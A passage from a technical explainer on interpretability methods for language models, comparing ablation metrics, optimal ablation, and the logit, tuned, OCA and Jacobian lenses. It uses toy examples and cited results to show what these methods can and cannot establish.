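$$\mathrm{DE} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(L)} - c_i + \tilde c\big) - W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(L)}\big).$$

Later components keep their normal values because their stored outputs are still in the sum. If the scale is frozen, the formula reduces to $\tilde u_v \cdot (\tilde c - c_i)/\sigma$ for token $v$. Recomputing the scale gives a somewhat different number.

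Only components at the predicted position can have a direct effect on the logits, because the logits are computed from the sum of the vectors that components write there. A vector written at an earlier position can influence the prediction only if an attention head moves information from it to the predicted position.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit in which a component matters without having a direct effect. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The neuron affects the logit directly, but the embedding of "Nobel" can't, because it sits one position too early. The head writes at the right position and could have a direct effect, but in this circuit it affects the logit only through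 the neuron. Ablating the head would destroy the prediction even though it has no direct effect on the logit.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinchilla. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. The effects of ablating the last layers were almost entirely direct, as one would expect with so few layers after them.

### How the metric can change the verdict

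In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the conclusions of such experiments depend on the metric. One test used the indirect object task, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads involved in GPT-2 small. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), push the model's prediction away from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda altered each prompt so that the other name became correct, copied the output of one head at a time from the normal run into the altered run, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

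Logit difference and KL divergence detected both of the opposing heads, but probability missed head 11.10. In the altered run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer had a starting probability of only 0.0005, and probability missed both heads. Logit difference still detected them because a logit has no lower limit.

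The metric also affected their results on factual recall. According to a well-known hypothesis, models retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject, for example at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of MLP layers at various positions and compared the summed effects at the last subject token with those at the subject's middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured in logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of swapping the subject, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the choice of metric changed even which tokens had the larger effect.

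Because of the softmax, adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5% but one of 30% to about 76%. Measuring changes in probability therefore makes components look most important when they act after the answer has already become fairly likely. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small solved none of the addition problems, so no ablation could lower its score. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, but an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top token. The log-probability of the right answer could show the damage in both cases.

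Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference as the main metric, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, in part because it ignores components that raise both names equally. But it can mislead when the patch goes into the altered run. The model is then confident in the wrong name, so any patch that simply damages the model will lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too. KL divergence requires no choice of tokens and captures any change in the output, even changes unrelated to the task.

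### What an ablation can establish

A changed prediction shows that the model depended on the component's output, but only for the prompts and the replacement tested. Showing that the component is important for a particular task requires controls, because removing almost any part of a network does some harm. Huang used half of the copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. So the copying task depends on these heads more than on most. But removing them also hurt performance on addition, and the difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

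Li and Subramani found the same problem on a larger scale. They studied five models on six tasks, from addition to science questions, and for each task collected the heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Ablating these sets usually did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size and make-up. However, with one of their two ranking methods, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The sets consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models apparently need for almost everything. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

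A small effect is also ambiguous. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one of them changes nothing, so testing components one at a time will miss both. Later components may also compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the normal run into the altered run finds both components, because restoring either one restores the answer. But patching in this direction misses both when the answer requires them together, because restoring only one isn't enough.

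The most general objection is that ablation may put a network in a state that no real input produces. Rushing and Nanda consider this a fundamental problem, since training did not prepare the model for such states. Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise show how such states can distort a result. On normal prompts of the indirect object task, the heads that copy the right name into the output gave that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of the repeated name, these heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them was much less effective after adding noise than after swapping names (a logit difference of 0.49 rather than 1.04). The noise had apparently disturbed the mechanism itself as well as removing the information it was meant to remove.

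An unnatural state isn't always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a divergence from natural hidden states harmless if it lies in directions that the following layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs never use. In the pernicious case, an experiment can produce the expected result through the wrong mechanism. All three intervention methods measured in the paper moved hidden states away from their natural distribution, but zero ablation was not one of them.

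In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to detect patches that change a model's answer through a normally inactive pathway. To create known cases, they added hidden pathways to four language models and designed them to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then patched hidden states to switch the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". The distance between a patched state and the nearest natural one did not distinguish the patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, those patches were, if anything, closer to natural states. Keeping a replacement close to the normal range therefore does not guarantee that it works through the model's usual mechanism. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning the model with later neurons confined to their usual ranges and checking whether the switched answer remained.

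Liu and Chen also applied this test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when the patches were optimised to work without the directions that normally carry the information. This suggests that simple interventions rarely succeed by pushing neurons outside their usual range, though the test is unreliable for pathways in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. The results also concern patches that aim for a specific new answer, whereas an ablation only has to disrupt the old one, which an unnatural state can do without any hidden pathway.

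Finally, an ablation doesn't show what a component represents. At the end of "The Colosseum is in", the hidden state reflects that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If zeroing an MLP layer destroys the answer "Rome", the loss of any of these could be the reason. Patching in the layer's output from a chosen donor prompt narrows this down. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while one from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark. If only the first affects the answer, the layer's contribution depends on the landmark, but the experiment doesn't show whether the layer retrieves the city or passes on the landmark's name for later layers to use in retrieving it.

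## How the lens and ablation are related

The logit lens is itself an ablation, since it gives the output the model would produce if every layer after a certain depth wrote zero. A typical ablation experiment instead removes one component and keeps the rest. Direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding to one component's output, equals the direct effect of ablating that component, with the sign reversed. These two identities explain why one might expect a strong reading to go with a large ablation effect.

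### The lens as an ablation of all later layers

Splitting the sum for the final state at layer $l$ gives

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

Belrose and colleagues obtain the lens by setting the sum to zero. In the notation of interventions,

$$z^{(l)} = z\big(\mathrm{do}(a^{(k)} = 0,\ m^{(k)} = 0 \ \text{for all } k > l)\big),$$

which is zero ablation of every attention and MLP output after layer $l$. It is enough to zero these outputs at the position being read. Whatever the later layers write at other positions could reach this one only through attention, and the attention outputs here are already zero. The researcher doesn't need to rerun the model either, since only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. The normalisation takes its scale from the truncated state, so the lens is an ablation with a recomputed scale.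 No later component is left that could respond to the removal.

The change from one lens reading to the next is also an ablation result, but it measures the effect of layer $l$ in a network with no later layers, while an ordinary ablation removes layer $l$ from the complete network. The two results can differ greatly. In the toy model, the embedding supplies $(2,0,0,0)$, component A adds $(4,0,0,0)$ and the last layer adds $(2,6,0,0)$. The lens gives token T a logit of 2.0 both before and after A, because A only triples the length of the state, which normalisation cancels. A therefore appears to contribute nothing. But when we ablate A in the full model, the final state becomes $(2,6,0,0)$, with a scale of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The logit of T falls from 1.6 to 0.63, and U becomes the top token. A keeps T ahead of U, but the lens misses this effect because U only enters the residual stream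 in the last layer, which the lens leaves out.

### What suffices and what is needed

Lens readings and ablation results do not imply each other. The lens shows what the model would predict if only the final normalisation and the unembedding followed layer $l$. Ablating a component shows whether the output depends on it when the rest of the model runs as usual.

Suppose a component in layer 10 writes "Paris" and the lens shows "Paris" from then on. If a head in layer 25 independently copies "Paris" from earlier in the prompt, the early layers are sufficient for the answer but not necessary, and ablating the layer 10 component may change the output very little.

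The rotated version of the toy model shows the opposite case. Its state before the last layer is $(0,0,0,6)$, so the lens gives each token a probability of one third. Suppose the last layer multiplies coordinate 4 by four thirds to get the 8 it writes for T. If we ablate the components that wrote the 6, the logit of T drops from 1.6 to 0. The output depends entirely on these components, but the lens doesn't detect their contribution.

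### Direct logit attribution as a direct effect

The direct logit attribution of component $i$ to token $v$ is its term in the component sum for that token's logit:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i(v) = \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot c_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma(h^{(L)}).$$

The divisor is the scale of the complete final state in the normal run. Applying the whole logit lens to $c_i$ alone would instead divide by the scale of $c_i$. A component that writes $(0.02, 0.06, 0, 0)$ would then get the same reading as one that writes $(2,6,0,0)$, although its influence on the output is a hundred times smaller. McGrath and colleagues therefore use the shared scale, which matches the model's own unembedding.

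With a frozen scale, replacing $c_i$ with $\tilde c$ has a direct effect of $\tilde u_v\cdot(\tilde c - c_i)/\sigma$, as the previous section showed. The part with $c_i$ is the attribution, so

$$\mathrm{DE}_i(v) = \frac{\tilde u_v\cdot\tilde c}{\sigma} - \mathrm{DLA}_i(v).$$

Under zero ablation, $\tilde c = 0$, so the direct effect is exactly $-\mathrm{DLA}_i(v)$. (McGrath and colleagues state this equality without the minus sign, but the sign follows from their derivation.) In the toy model, A's attribution to T is $4/5 = 0.8$, and the direct effect of zeroing A was −0.8.

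Under resample ablation, the donor's contribution remains. If A writes $(1,0,0,0)$ on the donor prompt, A's direct effect on T is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. McGrath and colleagues expect the donor's contribution to be negligible when the donors are well chosen.

Under mean ablation, the remaining term is the component's average contribution. A component that adds 3 to the logit of "the" on every prompt has an attribution of 3, but mean-ablating it has no direct effect on that logit. Direct logit attribution therefore uses a baseline of zero, so it includes the component's constant contribution as well as its response to the prompt.

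### Why a strong reading need not mean a large ablation effect

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in Chinchilla 7B, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's lens reading. They had expected the effect to be at least as large as the reading, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution to the logits and may also damage later layers that use its output.

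An exact formula shows what the expectation takes for granted. Suppose we zero component $i$ and let the rest of the model run. Let $c_j'$ be the new output of a later component $j$ at the predicted position, $h'$ the new final state and $\sigma'$ its scale. Adding and subtracting $\tilde u_v\cdot h'/\sigma$ splits the change in the logit into three parts:

$$\Delta z_v = \underbrace{-\frac{\tilde u_v\cdot c_i}{\sigma}}_{\text{minus the reading}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j\ \text{later}}\tilde u_v\cdot(c_j' - c_j)}_{\text{changes in later components}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma'}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\tilde u_v\cdot h'}_{\text{change of scale}}.$$

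Ablating A in the toy model causes a change of −0.97, made up of −0.80, −0.40 and +0.23. The last layer had been using A's output, so its contribution also shrinks, which adds to the drop. The smaller scale offsets 0.23 of the drop.

The ablation effect therefore matches the reading only under three assumptions:

- **No indirect effect:** later components don't use the ablated output to support the same token.
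- **Unchanged scale:** removing the component leaves the divisor of the final normalisation as it was.
- **No downstream response:** later components don't offset the loss.

Indirect effects and downstream responses both appear in the middle term of the formula, with opposite signs. Losing downstream support makes the ablation effect larger than the lens reading, while compensation by later components makes it smaller. Ablation can therefore still do at least as much damage as the reading suggests when indirect effects are supportive, but it does less if later components compensate strongly enough or the scale changes in the wrong direction.

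Wendler (2024) gives a simpler version for an attention head in a short research note, *Direct logit attribution*. It omits the normalisation and writes the logits as $W_U\,a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is the head's output and $R$ is everything the model computes afterwards. Wendler calls the second term the indirect effect. But later layers would still contribute to the logits if the head's output were set to zero, so ablating the head changes this term only by $W_U\big(R(0) - R(a)\big)$. The direct reading, $W_U\,a$, predicts the ablation effect exactly if this difference doesn't change the logits being measured, which is a strong condition for a head with dozens of layers after it.

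The condition holds automatically for the last layer, but a change in scale can still make the prediction wrong. In the toy model, the last layer's attribution to T is $2/5 = 0.4$, so removing the layer should lower the logit by 0.4. Instead the logit rises by 0.4, from 1.6 to 2.0, because the scale drops from 5 to 3.

### The choice of zero

Since the lens is a zero ablation, it has the same problems as other zero ablations. Belrose and colleagues describe zero as a somewhat arbitrary replacement. The lens removes the later layers' average output along with their response to the prompt, so the unembedding may receive a state unlike any it received in training.

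This can change which token appears to rank first. Suppose the toy model's last layer writes 6 to U's coordinate on every prompt, while the value it writes to T's coordinate is 2 on this prompt but varies across prompts and averages zero.

| Replacement for the last layer's output | State | Probabilities of T, U, V |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (the logit lens) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Its average, (0, 6, 0, 0) | (6, 6, 0, 0) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.11 |
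| None (the normal run) | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 |

According to the lens, T is already the model's prediction before the last layer. When the average replaces the last layer's output, T and U are tied, so the layer's response to this prompt determines which one the model predicts. Both replacements remove all prompt-specific information from the last layer, so the first two rows differ only because the replacements use different constants.

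Belrose and colleagues therefore first correct the lens by replacing the sum of later updates with a learned constant $b_l$, which gives $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)} + b_l)$. Their tuned lens also multiplies the state by a learned matrix.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson apply the idea of a learned constant to ablation in general. They define the importance of a component by asking how well the model could do at a task without it. The replacement must contain no information about the prompt, because otherwise the component would not be completely removed. Among all replacements that meet this condition, they choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones:

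$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\big\|\,p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = a))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of prompts for the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't do better. A resampled output is a random vector drawn without regard to the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for the individual vectors, none of which is lower than the loss for $a^*$. Any loss beyond that of $a^*$ is therefore spoofing.

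This extra loss can be infinite. Suppose a model has two possible inputs, gives probability 1 to a different answer for each, and relies on a single component to distinguish them. Ideally, a neutral replacement for the component's output would make the model give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Inserting the component's output from the other input makes the model give the correct answer a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite.

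The mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared distance. In a real transformer it may be far from the best.

On the indirect object task, Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with ablation using a carefully chosen donor, a copy of the prompt with different names. The two methods ranked the components in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation can therefore come close to the results of a tailored donor on tasks for which nobody can construct one, although agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right.

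Training the constants might teach the ablated model to do the task by other means. To test this, Li and Janson kept only a few hundred connections between components of GPT-2 small and replaced everything that would have passed through the others with trained constants. The loss was 0.18 when a search algorithm chose the connections and averaged 2.72 for random sets of similar size, so the constants could not produce the behaviour by themselves. Both figures come from a short training run, but a smaller test suggested that longer training would not help the random sets much. Li and Janson concede that the constants might still activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The replacement itself may also still do some damage, because a component that always conveys strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

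### The OCA lens

Li and Janson use the same approach to build a different lens, called Optimal Constant Attention (OCA). For the OCA lens at layer $l$, they replace the output of every later attention layer at the last position of the prompt with a learned constant, while the later MLP layers continue to run. They train the constants together to minimise the KL divergence from the model's actual output.

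The OCA lens blocks information from reaching the last position from earlier ones after layer $l$, so it tests whether the state there already contains enough context for the prediction. States that fail under the plain lens because they still need processing by MLP layers can pass this test. The OCA lens also has few parameters to train. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, its constants contain at most 76,800 numbers in total, while a tuned lens needs about 2.6 million for each layer.

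In this model, the OCA lens's loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer tested. The comparison is uneven because the OCA lens uses most of the model's remaining computation, while the tuned lens has to approximate all of it with one linear map and a constant. The OCA lens's low loss shows that the last position needs little further context after layer 35, but not that the unembedding could already decode the answer there.

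A lens can also predict the output well by relying on features that correlate with the answer but that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues proposed checking for this by changing the hidden state and comparing the effects on the lens and the model. Li and Janson ran this check on both lenses, setting one direction of the state at a time to its average value. They measured whether the directions with large effects on the lens also had large effects on the model, and whether the two sets of predictions changed in the same way. The OCA lens scored higher on both measures at every layer, and four other kinds of change to the state gave similar results. This is also partly due to how the OCA lens is built, since it passes the altered state through the same MLP layers as the model.

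The lens also recovered answers that the full model failed to give. Li and Janson used 15 text classification datasets with worked examples in the prompt, some deliberately wrong. They measured each lens's gain as the accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the final output. With wrong examples, the OCA lens had a larger gain than the tuned lens on 11 of the 15 datasets. On one dataset, where the task is to classify Wikipedia entries by topic, its gain was 28.8 percentage points, compared with 19.2 for the tuned lens.

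### A lens for a post-norm chess network

The truncation identity assumes a pre-norm model, in which nothing rescales the residual stream between layer $l$ and the final normalisation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, wanted to apply the lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is post-norm. This network treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens, processes them in 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. Each layer computes

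$$\hat h^{(l)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad h^{(l)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha \hat h^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat h^{(l)})\big),$$

with a fixed factor $\alpha \approx 2.34$. If one applied the output step directly to an intermediate state, the state would skip all the normalisations that it goes through in a normal run.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore went back to the definition of the lens as an ablation. They set all later attention and MLP outputs to zero but kept the normalisations, with scales recomputed from the truncated state. Each remaining step is then

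$$h \leftarrow \gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

and two such steps follow for every removed layer. The factor $\alpha$ cancels. The gains $\gamma$ have to stay because, in a normal run, they rescale everything that earlier layers wrote. The biases $\beta$ are vectors that the later layers add, like the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so the lens drops them too. This last choice made little difference: keeping the biases changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

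As a check that the readings made sense, the intermediate layers played chess against each other, always choosing the top move. The Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose from 351 for the input to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network.

The lens also revealed what Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output ranks another move higher. Among puzzles that met their criteria for requiring look-ahead, the network solved 23,601 and forgot 8,648. They argue against using a lens with trained corrections here, because training it to reproduce the final output penalises the disagreements they wanted to study. The same objection applies to the constants of the OCA lens.

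A zero ablation has the opposite weakness. The lens leaves out constants that the last layers normally add, which could cause some of the disagreement. Keeping the normalisation biases left the set of forgotten puzzles almost unchanged, but that test doesn't cover the average outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

Interventions on the full network give evidence that doesn't depend on the truncation. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the hidden state near the end of the network in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The final output then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first one layer before the end, they also set to zero a single attention weight that carries information about the player's move after next. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of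 these puzzles, so the readings there depended on the network's look-ahead.

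## Why the lens fails on some models, and how other lenses correct it

Leela Chess Zero needed an adapted lens because its network is post-norm. Pre-norm language models fit the unmodified lens formula, but for some of them the readings from most layers are still meaningless. Belrose and colleagues looked for the reasons and developed the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens takes its correction from the model's derivatives. The two can give very different readings of the same hidden state. The tuned lens is meant to predict the model's output, while the Jacobian lens is meant to show which words the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

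### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and tried a version that keeps the model's last layer:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(l)} + F_L(h^{(l)})\big),$$

where $F_L(h^{(l)})$ is what the last layer writes when it receives the earlier state as its input. This helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues ran this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the top tokens made no sense before layer 21.

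The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-2, the input token is no longer the top token after a single layer.

Readings that look sensible can still be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution at each layer over a large sample of text, averaged the model's output in the same way, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages:

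$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(L)}\,\|\,\bar p^{(l)}\big).$$

A lens has zero bias if it gives each token the right probability on average, even if it is wrong at many individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, even when the lens kept the model's last layer. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about one-sixteenth of the probability the model does, in a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M relative to Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, was 0.0068 bits.

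Belrose and colleagues argue that biased lens readings don't support the common description of them as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. A rational belief doesn't drift predictably, because someone who knows that their estimate will go up later should raise it now. The readings from GPT-Neo do drift predictably, because the lens gives the same tokens too little probability until the end of the network.

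These results are from 2023. The plain lens gives usable readings on many newer models, but its readings from early layers are still far from the final output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 true-or-false questions about short passages. In every model, the median KL divergence from the final output fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. Part of this gap exists because later layers are still computing the answer, so a better lens can remove only the part that the lens itself causes.

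### Three causes of misreading

Part of the bias comes from using zero to replace the later layers' output. Tokens that these layers favour on every prompt, like U in the toy model, score too low everywhere.

A few coordinates with very high variance can also distort a reading. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two such coordinates, which dominate the variance of the hidden states from then on. One way such coordinates can distort the reading is by increasing the normalisation scale. Suppose the toy model's state before the last layer is $(6,0,0,30)$ instead of $(6,0,0,0)$, and the last layer removes the 30 again. The unembedding gives coordinate 4 zero weight, but the scale rises from 3 to 15.3. The lens then gives T a logit of 0.39 instead of 2.0 and a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.79, even though the model's output is unchanged.

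The remaining cause is representational drift, in which a model encodes the same information in different directions at different depths. The rotated toy model, with the state $(0,0,0,6)$ before its last layer, is an extreme case. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in real models by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the coordinates vary together. After they removed the two outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it, so an unembedding trained on final states may decode earlier ones incorrectly. This evidence is indirect because a layer that adds new information also changes the covariance.

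### The tuned lens

The tuned lens applies an affine map, a matrix $A_l$ plus a constant $b_l$, to the hidden state before the usual output step:

$$z^{(l)}_{\mathrm{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l\big).$$

The constant stands in for the average of the later updates. The matrix translates from the coding at layer $l$ to the coding of the final state, and it can also shrink outlier coordinates. Belrose and colleagues train one such map for each layer and leave the model's own weights unchanged, including the unembedding. The training loss is the KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's actual output:

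$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(L)}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{(l)}_{\mathrm{tuned}})\big)\Big].$$

Training starts from the identity map, which is the plain logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. Training a full set of maps takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning information that the model lacks.

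Across the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), which is expected if the coding drifts gradually. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so fine-tuning had changed the coding very little.

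The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stops changing and the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. If hard questions need both more training and more layers, the two numbers should correlate positively. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with reported results. On one of these tasks, recognising duplicate questions, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens. However, the logit lens gave the higher correlation on three of the 11 tasks.

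### Causal tests of the tuned lens

To check for features that a lens uses but the model ignores, Li and Janson used a method that Belrose and colleagues designed for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues first searched for the direction whose mean ablation changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the normal and altered outputs.

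At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model.

A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model but push them towards different tokens. Belrose and colleagues ran a second test on Pythia 160M, in which they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along them with values from another text. They then measured whether the lens's log-probabilities and the model's moved the same way, using a form of cosine similarity that gives little weight to rare tokens. This measure, which they call stimulus-response alignment, rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

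These tests penalize a lens that relies on irrelevant correlations. They can't show whether the lens reports what a layer already expresses, because a lens that reproduced all the later layers exactly would pass both tests perfectly.

### What a learned map can supply by itself

The rotated toy model shows how a tuned lens can learn to copy the computation of later layers. The last layer turns the 6 in coordinate 4 into an 8 for T and adds its constant 6 for U. Both steps are affine, so training can find a map that does the same, and the lens then reads the final output from the state $(0,0,0,6)$. The reading predicts the output correctly, but it doesn't show that the last layer still had to compute it. In a real transformer, the later layers are nonlinear and an affine map can only approximate them, so the problem is smaller but remains.

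Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. On one prompt, the model has to reach "Mars" before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards, while "Mars" appeared in only some of the readings, at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word will come next, then shows the most likely word of that kind at every layer.

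In the first third of the same model, nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. The constant is the same for every prompt, so a better average prediction at an early layer doesn't necessarily mean the lens has found information there.

This objection is more serious for some uses than for others. A learned map is the right tool for estimating how early a linear map could predict the output. It is less suitable for finding intermediate steps. Sandmann and colleagues similarly considered it unsuitable for finding forgotten puzzles.

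### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a map that reflects what the model does with a hidden state, so they based it on derivatives. If someone changes the state at layer $l$ and position $t$ by a small amount, the final states at that position and at later ones change too. For small enough changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this matrix:

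$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad z^{(l)}_{J} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(J_l h^{(l)}\big).$$

To estimate the average, Gurnee and colleagues run the model on 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. For each coordinate of the final state, they backpropagate to find how strongly that coordinate depends on every earlier hidden state. Averaging over positions and sequences gives one square matrix, $J_l$, per layer. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, they usually stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

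The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a general tendency to say a word and how the model uses the state in that context. Averaging is supposed to keep only the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens can also pick up words the model may say later.

Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens ignores features that only correlate with the output. Suppose a feature of the hidden state reliably accompanies the word "Paris" in the output, but no later component uses it. Training would give this feature weight in a tuned lens because it helps predict the output. The J-lens gives it no weight because the derivative of the output with respect to the feature is zero. The J-lens also has no constant term, so it doesn't restore the average vector that later layers add.

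In the rotated toy model, the corrected states and readings for $(0,0,0,6)$ are as follows.

| | State passed to the output step | Probabilities of T, U, V |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 0, 0, 6) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Tuned lens | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 |
| Jacobian lens | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Model's output | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 |

The J-lens finds T, which depends on the state, but omits the constant for U, which doesn't. It predicts the output less accurately than the tuned lens.

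The J-lens works unusually well on the toy model because the model's last layer is affine. In a nonlinear network, a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state. Averaging can also cancel real effects. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the average derivative is zero.

### How the J-lens performs on Claude models

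To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked this word at any layer. The J-lens scored best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, and larger for the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhyme planning. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts, where the researchers took the readings at a full stop or a line break.

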